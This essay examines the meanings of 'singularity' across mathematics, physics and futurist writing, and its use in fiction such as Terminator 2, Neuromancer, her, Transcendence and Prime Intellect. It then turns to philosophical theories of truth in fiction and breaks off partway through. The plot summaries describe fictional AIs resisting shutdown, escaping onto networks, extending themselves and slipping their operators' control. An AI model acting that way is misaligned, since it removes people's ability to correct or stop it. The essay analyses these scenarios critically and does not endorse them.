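# Can a fictional AI cross the singularity? What the word means and what would count as a crossing

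## What "singularity" means and where the word comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when intelligence greater than human appears and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. Writers on the future use the word in three main senses. The first is self-sustaining improvement, in which AI helps produce more capable AI and this feedback is strong enough to speed up progress without added human effort or hardware. The second is a limit on prediction, the point after which people can no longer foresee events because minds more intelligent than theirs shape them. The third and loosest sense is the acceleration of technology as a whole over centuries.

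Films, novels and games often use the word differently, for something a single AI can reach. The phrase "the AI reached the singularity" could mean that it became more intelligent, became conscious, or passed a threshold that gave it new abilities. The three senses don't immediately settle which, because none of them began as a description of one machine's condition.

### The word in mathematics and physics

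In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. If x is the number of years left before some date, the formula describes growth that reaches infinity on that date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. Exponential growth has no such point, since a quantity that doubles every year is finite in every year. Much of what people call the singularity is therefore not one in the mathematical sense. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* adds that at such a point the equation ceases to give physically useful results. A singularity in a formula is often a sign that the formula has stopped describing the world, and need not mean that anything in the world has become infinite.

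Physicists use the word in a related sense. *Singularities and Black Holes* (Curiel, Visser and Doboszewski, 2025) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. The best-known kind, the gravitational singularity, lies inside a black hole, a region from which nothing can escape, not even light. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Black Holes* describe it as having infinite density and zero volume. Curiel and colleagues report that physicists often view such a singularity as an end or "edge" of spacetime, which would have no far side to reach, though they warn that the idea of an edge is hard to make precise.

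The line a traveller could cross is the event horizon, the boundary of the region of no return. It has no substance. A small enough patch of curved spacetime looks like any other, so someone who falls through the horizon notices nothing odd in the immediate surroundings, as the physics blog Backreaction explains in *10 things you should know about black holes* (2019). The horizon is defined by a fact about the future, that no signal sent from inside will ever get out, and the traveller has no instrument that can detect this on the spot.

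A phrase like "crossed the singularity" combines two parts of a black hole. A traveler crosses the horizon without noticing and ends up at the singularity. People who talk about AI tend to use whichever idea suits them. *AI singularity explained*, by Shivam, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the present moment to falling into a black hole. His point was that one may be unable to tell from the inside when the crossing happens, which is a property of the horizon.

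### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, published a year after von Neumann's death in February 1957, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and of changes in how people live. The acceleration made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

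That single sentence is all we have of the remark, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. It doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, which suggests that he was talking about the direction of a civilisation. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term that both men would have known. As x approaches zero, 1/x simply grows in size towards infinity, whereas a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value. That behaviour suits the idea that anything might happen, but Ulam does not explain the phrase, and von Neumann may have meant nothing so exact.

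The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the concept, which others later named. Good also touched on a limit to prediction in an aside, remarking that later machines will all be the work of ultraintelligent ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

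Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he recalled that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The centre is the singularity itself, though the black hole's horizon is what hides it from view. Vinge objected to this barrier partly as a writer, because he thought it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write.

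Ten years later, Vinge developed the idea at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks and their users might do so together; people might merge so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain itself. Three of the four include human beings in the superhuman intelligence, and the last needs no thinking machine. For Vinge, then, an AI is one possible cause of the singularity, and the singularity is the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

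Vinge separated his idea from von Neumann's, which he read as still concerned with normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Some pages later, discussing how the Singularity might fail to happen, he instead named the "intellectual runaway" as its essence. Superhuman minds might appear without a runaway, if they then improved slowly or not at all. A fair amount of later confusion is already present in this founding essay, which also relies on accelerating change because it bases its dates on a steady trend in computer hardware.

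The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His argument relies more on extrapolating exponential trends in technology than on runaway machines, and he expected human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045.

### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007 people were mixing up the meanings so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, sorted them into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

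The core claim of Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that minds better than ours will make a future that differs in kind from anything more gadgets could bring. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as clever as such a mind could know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky put himself with Good in the third school, whose core claim is that greater intelligence goes into making still greater intelligence. Its strong claim is that this feedback loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until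 it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another, but that the strong ones tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that no human can make such a prediction. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the curve is wrong, because progress will be much faster once the thinking happens at the speed of transistors. These two claims also conflict with each other, though a little less obviously, because a rapid rise to minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours is already a fairly detailed prediction about a future that should be unpredictable under the Event Horizon claim.

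How much this contradiction matters depends on how strongly one holds the claims. Vinge gave a date range for the singularity and called what follows unknowable. Those claims are consistent, because one can predict when an event will happen without knowing what comes after it. The contradiction matters when someone takes the smooth curve from one school and the explosion from another and treats them as a single event. Yudkowsky called this mixture "Singularity paste".

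His claim that Vinge coined the word, and that the Event Horizon thesis is therefore its original meaning, needs a small correction. Vinge does seem to have been the first to speak of a technological singularity as the creation of minds greater than ours, but Vinge himself pointed to Ulam's sentence about accelerating change as a precursor.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) sorts the uses differently, into three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In what he takes to be the core sense, Good's recursive mechanism produces an intelligence explosion. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, and only this sense keeps the mathematical meaning illustrated by 1/x.

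### AGI, superintelligence and consciousness

Three other ideas are often called the singularity. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* piece that describes the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger, which is close to a description of AGI. Shivam gives the more usual view, that AGI is a milestone which could come before a singularity in the sense of self-sustaining improvement. If an AGI cost ten times as much to run as the researchers it could replace, for example, its owners would have a machine that equals people but would gain very little speed from it. A singularity could also begin before AGI, since a system that was hopeless at law or nursing, and so fell short of AGI, might still be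 good enough at AI research to start self-sustaining improvement.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *The singularity*, Chalmers's (2012) reply to his commentators, defines the singularity as a rapid increase to that level of ability, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones in turn. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without a singularity in this sense, for example if human researchers reached it through eighty years of gradual work. Superintelligence is more closely connected to the limit on prediction, because a mind far above ours would defeat our forecasts, but that limit is still a fact about forecasters' abilities rather than a kind of machine.

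The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a machine to have experiences. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) measure intelligence by how efficiently an agent brings about what it prefers across many domains, so a machine that felt nothing could be intelligent and go on to design its successor. The confusion between the singularity and consciousness can be traced to Vinge, who wrote of computers that are "awake", networks that may "wake up", and researchers taken by surprise because all their previous models were "catatonic". It is easy to conclude from this language that the singularity is the moment when a machine begins to have experiences.

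Vinge himself muddied this by citing the philosopher John Searle among the reasons the singularity might never come. In his best-known argument, Searle grants that a program might behave exactly as if it understood, but denies that it would understand. If he is right, machines may never become conscious in the sense that matters to him, but they could still design better chips. A story in which a computer says "I am" for the first time may be a good story about consciousness, but it leaves open whether any of the three kinds of singularity has occurred.

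### What a threshold needs

Crossing implies a threshold, a value of some quantity at which behaviour changes in kind. Water at sea level, for example, boils when its temperature reaches 100 °C. A claim that an AI "crossed the threshold" is hard to assess until someone specifies the quantity, its critical value and the thing being measured. These three differ between the senses of "singularity".

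Self-sustaining improvement has the clearest candidates for a quantity and a critical value. In Yudkowsky's strong version, the quantity is the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers, and the critical value is 1. At 0.9, one improvement leads to about nine more before the process dies out. At 1.1, the process keeps growing until something outside stops it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that produces more capable AI, happens in both cases and can go on for years below 1. Shivam treats it as a threshold that one can check because a system either is doing it or is not, but a process at 0.9 would pass that test even though it dies out.

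The chain-reaction comparison also helps with the third blank. Criticality is a property of an assembly of uranium atoms rather than of any single atom, and metal that is harmless as a thin sheet may go critical when someone shapes it into a ball. Similarly, the number of further improvements is a property of a whole research process, which includes the AI, the computers it runs on, the experiments it has the resources to run and whatever people still do. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, separates three feedback loops through which AI could speed its own progress: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. An explosion might fail to start from software alone but start once AI is improving the chips too. The AI could be identical in both cases, so whether anything has crossed the line would depend on what else is in the loop.

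If the singularity is a limit on prediction, it depends on the gap in ability between the minds that shape events and the minds that try to foresee them. The strong Event Horizon claim puts the critical gap at zero, since it holds that a forecaster must be at least as clever as whatever is being forecast. Vinge wrote that the change would throw away all the previous rules "from the human point of view", and that qualification is important because a machine we cannot predict might be predictable to another machine of equal ability. The black hole is therefore a slightly misleading comparison, because its horizon is in the same place for everybody outside. The horizon at sea is a closer one, because it is farther away for someone standing higher up.

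With accelerating change, the quantity is the pace of a whole civilisation's technology. The critical value is hard to identify because each doubling on an exponential curve looks like the one before, so no point on it is special. Ulam's sentence implies that there is such a point without saying where. Vinge also implied one when he compared the singularity to a shock wave that draws closer "as we accelerate through the critical speed", but he gave no figure for the speed, and his "we" means everybody. If a story uses "singularity" in this sense, its AI reached the singularity only by existing when it happened, as everyone else alive then did.

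## How stories use the word

Several of the best-known stories about an AI that passes a point of no return never call that point the singularity. Readers and journalists have added the label, and they apply it to quite different events. A computer may become conscious, escape the people who run it, merge with another mind, lose interest in human beings and leave, or come to know and control nearly everything. One story may contain two or three of these events. In stories that do use the word, it usually refers to something that happens to a whole society, which is closer to what Vinge meant.

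### The word in science fiction

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, especially when artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. It also includes "the transition to posthumanity", a change so deep that people may no longer count as human. Only the part about artificial general intelligence is mainly about machines.

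The fiction that the dictionary quotes is also about societies. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), a character describes Singularity as a future time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. A speaker in Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996) wants to contain any AI capable of improving itself, and promises that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire and lightning. The speaker has AI in mind, but the Singularity is still a force that people face together. The critic and novelist Damien Broderick (2012) writes that the Singularity in the work of Vinge, Stross and other science fiction writers "usually begins with artificial intelligence", a description that makes AI the start of a larger event.

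By 1994 the idea was familiar enough for the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* to joke about it as an illness whose sufferers found genetic engineering obsolete. General dictionaries took longer to include the word. In February 2010 Jeff Prucher, editor of the science fiction dictionary *Brave New Words*, told a linguists' mailing list that he knew of only one other dictionary with Vinge's sense, Wiktionary. He hadn't seen the word in further extended use either, though he said he hadn't really been looking. This is weak evidence that the looser popular uses were still uncommon then. A year later the *New Yorker* explained the Singularity to its readers as "the 'Matrix' moment", after the 1999 film in which machines have long since defeated humanity and keep people in a simulation. Someone who learned the word from that sentence could easily take it to mean the day machines defeat humanity.

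### Waking up and escaping control

James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives the most precise date. A robot from 2029 explains how the war between people and machines began. The American military puts a computer system called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, starts to learn at a geometric rate, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

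Geometric growth means exponential growth, which has no special point, so the learning rate can't explain why Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 rather than a day earlier or later. The Terminator doesn't list anything that Skynet could do at 2:15 but not at 2:13. Skynet already controlled the weapons, because people had taken human decisions out of strategic defence weeks before. The change seems to be in what Skynet wants, since it now has an existence to protect. The scene combines becoming self-aware with escaping control, and the escape depends heavily on people having already removed human decisions.

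Skynet's origin is odder. Brock University's *Terminator II*, a short summary of the film, credits machines that learn and think to the neural net processor, a breakthrough by the computer scientist Dyson. But Dyson is working from a damaged chip that his employer, Cyberdyne, already had, and he was told not to ask where it came from. It came from an earlier Terminator, which Skynet built and sent back in time. An AI therefore does help to produce AI in this story, but nothing improves as a result, because the loop leads back to the same machine.

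### Merging and leaving

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) appeared a year after Vinge's column in *Omni*. Its two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, belong to a wealthy family, and a police force named after Alan Turing exists to stop such machines from becoming more intelligent. Wintermute plans and acts in the world, while Neuromancer has a stable personality and can preserve copies of the dead. Wintermute has a built-in drive to merge with Neuromancer, but its design prevents it from knowing the password needed to do so. It recruits the hacker Case and a team of criminals. In the decisive scene, Case breaks through the AIs' electronic defences with a virus, and a member of the family gives up the password.

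Even before the merger, Wintermute impersonates people Case knows and kills three Turing officers with gardening machines. Afterwards the combined mind tells Case that it has become the matrix, the worldwide network of data, and that it has found another of its kind in the Centauri system. Case asks how things are different, and whether it runs the world now. It answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." Case spends his pay on new organs and equipment and finds another job. If the merger is a crossing, it leaves the hacker who brought it about with much the same life as before.

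In Spike Jonze's film *her* (2013), the machines lose interest in people. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer. She tells him that "in every moment I'm evolving, just like you", a line quoted at the top of TV Tropes' *her (2013)*. Later she briefly goes offline, and he panics. When she returns, she explains that she and other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter. Theodore then discovers that she is talking to thousands of others while she talks to him, and is in love with hundreds of them. Soon all the operating systems leave for somewhere she struggles to describe.

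The upgrade, made by a group of AI systems, is a clear case of AI improving AI, but Jonze mentions it almost in passing. His film is about the growing distance between the couple. Nobody loses control of a weapon, and the city looks the same after the machines have gone. The romance ends because Samantha has outgrown it. She says she was changing all along, so it is hard to tell whether the upgrade caused this or only made it obvious to Theodore.

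### Knowing nearly everything

*Transcendence* (2014), directed by Wally Pfister, uses the word. Will Caster, an AI researcher, tells an audience that a sentient machine, once online, would soon have more analytical power than everyone who has ever lived combined. He says some scientists call this the Singularity, but he calls it transcendence. His description has the parts of a threshold, with analytical power as the quantity, the total for everyone ever born as the critical value, and a single machine as the thing that reaches it. However, Caster does not explain how to measure the machine's power or the human total, and no later scene includes an announcement that a machine has passed the threshold.

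When anti-technology activists fatally poison Caster, his wife Evelyn and a friend copy his mind into a computer. The decisive scene comes when Evelyn connects the copy to the internet as the activists close in. Until then it runs on equipment in one building, which someone could smash. Afterwards it spreads across the network, makes a fortune on the financial markets and builds a laboratory under a desert town. Within a few years it uses microscopic machines to heal sick people and can act through their bodies. The connection gives it access to computers, data and money without immediately changing the program itself. Its later powers come from what it does with that access.

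*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel by Williams with a 1994 copyright date, describes a similar rise in far more technical detail. Prime Intellect is a computer with ten million processors, each more than ten thousand times faster than a human nerve cell. They communicate instantly through the "Correlation Effect", an invented loophole in quantum mechanics. Its creator, Lawrence, doesn't know how intelligent it is. The company that paid for it plans to close the project within two months, so Prime Intellect looks for something useful to offer and asks him for the experimental data on the effect. In less than a minute, it finds that physicists have misunderstood quantum mechanics for decades and works out how to send signals over any distance and to move matter instantly. Williams writes that this "was really the moment the world changed", though nobody involved knew it at the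 time.

The machine had the same processors and programs as it had that morning, and some new data. Williams adds that this feat was the first clear sign of how far the machine surpassed every person and team of people, which implies that it already had the ability and nobody had tested it. The moment that changes the world is therefore a discovery in physics rather than a change to the machine.

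Prime Intellect improves itself later the same day. It must obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids it to let a human being come to harm. It scans a nearby hospital and tries to save a 106-year-old woman who has cancer and has just received an overdose of morphine, but it soon runs short of computing power. One of its programs, which searches for new associations, then produces the idea that a machine able to rearrange matter could also extend itself. Prime Intellect copies its circuits into a spare silicon crystal, which takes nearly fifteen minutes, plus another five for checks. The new block is about a metre long and nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. Difficult tasks become trivial, and Prime Intellect calls this "enlightenment". Williams calls the crystal an extension, and says that Lawrence would probably have done the same thing if the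 company had given him another hundred million processors.

Lawrence loses control of Prime Intellect somewhere in between, at no stated time. After the first teleportations, he realises that he could go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, with a good chance of success "for the moment", but he can't bring himself to do it. By the time a general points a gun at him and tells him to turn the machine off, he doubts that cutting the power would work. Prime Intellect soon replaces all the radioactive material on the planet, which disarms every nuclear weapon.

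Know Your Meme's *The Metamorphosis of the Prime Intellect* describes the book as a story about an intelligence explosion that brings about a technological singularity. In a later scene among the ruins, the characters call this event "the Night of Miracles" and "the Change". In his notes on the book's science, Williams traces the premise to 1982, the year Vinge first spoke of a technological singularity. He wanted to carry an "exponential curve of information access" as far as possible, so he assumed that the universe is a big computer. A machine that understands such a universe can read and rewrite anything in it, so in this novel knowing everything means being able to do anything. A machine in our universe, by contrast, might know exactly what was wrong with a patient and still have no cure.

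### A novel whose characters disagree about the date

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) uses the word constantly, and its characters argue about what it means. The novel follows one family through decades of accelerating change. In the fifth chapter, some of the characters are software copies of human minds, travelling to another star on a ship the size of a drinks can. They are sitting in a simulated Amsterdam bar when a journalist called Donna asks whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, where it is.

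Pierre compares the singularity to the Christian rapture, in which believers leave their bodies and fly up to heaven. Pressed for a date, he says it happened four years ago, when the ship's passengers began to run as software. Su Ang puts it decades earlier, when the father of their leader, Amber, freed some uploaded lobsters. Boris objects that it hasn't happened yet, because a singularity requires an infinite rate of change and a future that nobody living before it can predict. Pierre then changes his mind and gives 11 a.m. on 6 June 1969, when the first packets passed between two computers on what became the internet. Since then, he argues, everyone has lived in a universe that nobody could have predicted from earlier events. The exact time is part of the joke, and the date is also wrong, because the real network carried its first message on 29 October 1969.

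Their answers differ because they define the singularity differently. Nobody disputes the facts, such as when the lobsters got away or when the ship set off. Boris combines the mathematical sense with the limit on prediction, Pierre bases his 1969 date on the limit on prediction alone, and Ang means a fundamental change in the human condition. When she points out that they are human minds running on a computer the size of a fingertip, in orbit around a brown dwarf, Boris retreats a little and says that the singularity is nonsense but uploading isn't. His position is defensible, because he can accept every event on Ang's list without agreeing that together they make up a further event called the singularity.

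Outside fiction, some people also place the singularity in the past. The SF Encyclopedia records a suggestion much like Pierre's, that life with the internet and mobile phones is already beyond what earlier versions of our culture could have predicted. The blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution, which in its account was over by the end of 1918.

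Nobody in the bar proposes the day a machine became conscious, although the novel contains at least two candidates. One is Aineko, the family's robot cat. Ang mentions in passing that Aineko "wasn't conscious back then, but later", and gives no date. The other is the group of lobsters. In the first chapter an artificial mind, later revealed to be the lobsters, telephones Amber's father, Manfred, and asks for help to defect from Russia. A Terminator film might have started its war with this call, but Manfred takes the caller for a relic of the Cold War and throws the phone into a canal.

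Stross also seems to supply a date of his own. Between two scenes of the same chapter, the narrator sends greetings "from the last megasecond before the discontinuity" (a megasecond is about eleven and a half days). By then the solar system is doing as much thinking as a million billion ordinary human minds. This computation is spread over people, companies, software and swarms of robots, so the discontinuity can't be attributed to any one machine. The crew are light-years away and receive only a brief summary of the news.

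The novel's three parts are titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", like points marked on a curve. Mathematically, it would be a strange curve. A point of inflexion is where a curve starts bending the other way. An exponential curve has no such point, and on an S-shaped curve it is where growth begins to slow, rather than speed up towards a singularity. Stross probably just means a turning point, as people usually do when they use the phrase.

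### Why stories prefer a dated moment

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), the best-known survey of the field, examines 300 fictional and nonfictional works. It organizes its findings into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear, rather than sorting stories by thresholds. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will gratify their desires and fear that humans will no longer need each other, which is roughly the plot of *her*. They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will rise up, as Skynet does.

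These categories describe what people stand to gain or lose, so we can't use them to measure how often a fictional AI passes a dated threshold. But Cave and Dihal also argue that control links each hope to its fear, which helps explain why writers like dates. A gradual loss of control is much harder to put into a scene than an operator reaching for a switch and finding that it no longer works. Cameron and Williams both include an attempt or a chance to cut the power, and the suspense depends on a last moment when someone could have done it. Stories of this kind also have a long history, which *AI narratives*, by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, traces back to the intelligent machines imagined in ancient Greece.

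A single machine is useful for similar reasons. It can speak, want things and be the hero's enemy or lover, and it gives the hero something to destroy. In *Terminator 2* the heroes persuade Dyson to help them blow up his laboratory, and the plan makes sense because all the dangerous research is there. If a dozen companies had been close to the same processor, the explosion would have delayed the disaster by only a few months.

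Forecasters usually describe a situation that is less convenient for a story. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which run through software, chip design and chip factories. These belong to different organisations and move at different speeds. A change in the strength of the feedback would show up, if at all, as a trend in figures collected over months or years. It would have no location and might have no obvious victim. A film could show a researcher looking at a graph of the trend, but the audience would probably want to see what it led to.

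Stross gets closest to dramatising the process, but his characterisation suffers for it. The essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* points out that a decade passes between chapters, and that the later vignettes about the state of the world read more like news bulletins than the first one does. Readers learn about much of the acceleration from these bulletins, while the scenes are about lawsuits, parents and love affairs.

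Other writers keep the event offstage. The SF Encyclopedia explains that if the minds on the far side are incomprehensible by definition, an author has to avoid portraying them directly. One way is to tell the story from the viewpoint of people the change has left behind, such as those in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) who are immune to a biological transformation. Other authors stop before the takeoff, as David Marusek does in *Counting Heads* (2005), or begin long after it with an unusual character whom present-day readers can understand. In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the Singularity produced a superintelligence called the Eschaton well before the story starts. According to a review in Strange Horizons, it happened so quickly that humanity was unaware of it at first.

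Popular explanations still describe the singularity as a moment that could be dated, even when they leave machines out of the definition. io9's *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?* defines it as "the moment when a civilization changes so much" that earlier generations could not understand its rules and technologies. But a civilisation is unlikely to change in a moment, and the same article later refers to rapid scientific and technological changes rather than a single change.

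Even the exact dates in these stories are given by someone looking back. The Terminator knows about 2:14 a.m. because it comes from 2029, and Williams's narrator can identify the moment the world changed because he knows how the day ended. Lawrence was in the room at that moment, but he was on the telephone and trying to follow the words on his screen.

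## The view that the story decides

If the Terminator says that Skynet became self-aware at 2:14 a.m., a viewer who insists on 2:20 is wrong about the film, because there is no real hardware or logbook to check. This suggests that a fictional AI has reached the singularity if the author says it has.

This answer fits how people usually treat fiction. *Poetic License* describes a general belief that authors can make whatever they want true in their own stories, and readers accept talking mice and flying cars without asking how they work. If an author can create a machine just by writing a sentence, the author can presumably take it past the singularity the same way. A reader who objects that no real computer could do this has misunderstood what kind of book it is.

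However, many things are true in a story that its author never wrote down. A defender of the view therefore needs a rule for working out from the text everything a reader should accept as true in the story. The two best-known rules come from the philosophers David Lewis and Kendall Walton.

### Lewis and the closest worlds

In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) analyses sentences such as "Holmes lives on Baker Street". This is false as a claim about London, since no such man lived there, but it is the right answer to a question about Holmes. Lewis proposes that the sentence has a silent prefix, "in the Sherlock Holmes stories", which moves the question from our world to other possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been.

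The worlds that matter are those where someone tells the story as known fact. In these worlds the storyteller really reports what happened, which Conan Doyle only pretended to do. Requiring knowledge answers an objection from another philosopher, Saul Kripke. Suppose that by coincidence a real detective did everything that Holmes does, and Conan Doyle had never heard of him. The stories would still be fiction. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) treats the truthful telling as part of the story, and a coincidence about the detective's deeds would not make that part true.

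This still leaves too many worlds. In some of them Holmes has three nostrils, since the narrator never says how many he has. Lewis therefore keeps only the worlds that differ least from a chosen background. A third nostril would be a needless difference, so Holmes has two nostrils in the worlds that remain.

Lewis offers two backgrounds, the world as it really is and the world as the author's community believed it to be. Usually the same things are true in a story on either background. An exception is the illness of Katerina Ivanovna in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. She has flushed cheeks and a persistent, bloody cough, and readers today say that she has tuberculosis. *Fictional Reality* (Blumberg and Holguín 2024) points out that Dostoevsky did not know that a bacterium causes the disease. It is true in the novel that bacteria are making her ill if the background is the real world,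 but not if the background is what Russians believed in 1866.

The choice matters more for AI. Suppose a film ends just as a machine starts to rewrite its own code. If the background is the real facts, whether a runaway follows depends on how such a machine would fare, which nobody knows for certain. If the background is the community's beliefs, it depends on what the film's first audience took for granted. If nearly everyone believed that such a machine would soon surpass people, then in the film it does, even if a real one would stop improving within a week. The community's beliefs probably suit such endings better, because a director can count on what the audience expects but knows no more than anyone else about the facts. With that background, the same last scene would have had a different outcome if it had been shot in 1955 for people with no such expectation.

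Other stories can also add to the background. In his postscripts, Lewis takes up Walton's idea that a storyteller and an audience play a game in which the audience pretends to learn history. He notes that people can learn history from several sources at once. His example is a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire even if his own tale hardly mentions it, because dragons in other tales do. By the same reasoning, if a storyteller says only that an AI "reached the singularity", earlier films might add the idea that the machine is now awake and dangerous.

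Who makes the announcement also matters. Lewis discusses a song in which an old stockman called Ugly Dave boasts about his riding, whipping and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". In the song, Dave's boasts are lies. When a machine in a novel proclaims its own singularity, or a company does so in a press release, the story may likewise establish only that the claim was made. In *Accelerando*, Pierre gives two different dates for the singularity in one conversation. The view that the story decides is therefore plausible only for statements that the author gives readers no reason to doubt.

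### Walton and the instruction to imagine

Walton begins with games, such as one in which children in a wood agree to treat every tree stump as a bear. He calls the stumps props and the agreement a principle of generation, a rule that turns facts about props into truths in the game. A stump hidden in a thicket is therefore a bear in the game, even if no child has noticed it. As Semeijn (2023) summarises Walton's account, a proposition is true in a game of make-believe if and only if the rules require the players to imagine it. A novel is also a prop, and its words, together with the conventions of reading, determine what readers are to imagine.

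This seems to support the view more directly than Lewis does. When the author writes that the machine reached the singularity, the sentence is an instruction to imagine that it did, and so in the story it did. This holds even if there is no possible world in which everything in the book is true. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler wrote a story, "The Tower of Goldbach", in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, she argues that readers can imagine this by attending to different parts of the story at different times. If an author can make a contradiction in arithmetic true in a story, it seems easy to make a singularity true in one.

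Walton later gave up half of his definition, writing in 2015 that an instruction to imagine something is necessary for its truth in a story but not sufficient. A work may therefore call on readers to imagine things that are not true in it. García-Carpintero disputes the examples that changed Walton's mind and defends a related account. Kathleen Stock is closer still to the view that the story decides, since she holds that the content of a fiction is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine. On her theory, a singularity happens in a story if the author sincerely intends readers to imagine one.

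### What a story leaves open

Conan Doyle never gives the number of hairs on Holmes's head. In some of Lewis's closest worlds the number is odd and in others it is even, so neither answer is true in the stories, although it is true that the number is one or the other. Fictional machines are incomplete in the same way. A novel might mention in passing that an AI reached the singularity and say nothing more about it. In some of the closest worlds the machine designed its own successors, while in others human engineers did all the work and the machine became too clever for anyone to predict. It is then neither true nor false in the novel that the machine improves itself, and closer reading would not settle the question.

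Blumberg and Holguín reject this. They argue that each fiction corresponds to a single world, in which Holmes has an exact number of hairs, though nobody, including Conan Doyle, could find out what it is. Lewis called such a view absurd. Blumberg and Holguín's main evidence is that people can be curious about these questions, which is hard to explain if there is nothing to be curious about. One unsettled question they mention is whether Deckard, the hero of *Blade Runner*, is an artificial human. Viewers who argue about Deckard seem to think that one side is right, though they may really be arguing about which answer makes the better film. If Blumberg and Holguín are correct, authors decide less than the simple view claims. There would be an answer to whether the machine in the divorce novel improves itself, even though the novel's author neither chose it nor knows it.

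### Facts that an author cannot overrule

The main objection is that readers sometimes refuse to believe what an author writes. In Brian Weatherson's very short story "Death on a Freeway", Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig decides they are causing the traffic jam and shoots them. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere else. Readers accept the jam, the gun and the shooting, but not the conclusion. Gendler describes the typical response as "That's what you think". The reader takes the conclusion as the narrator's opinion rather than as a fact about the story.

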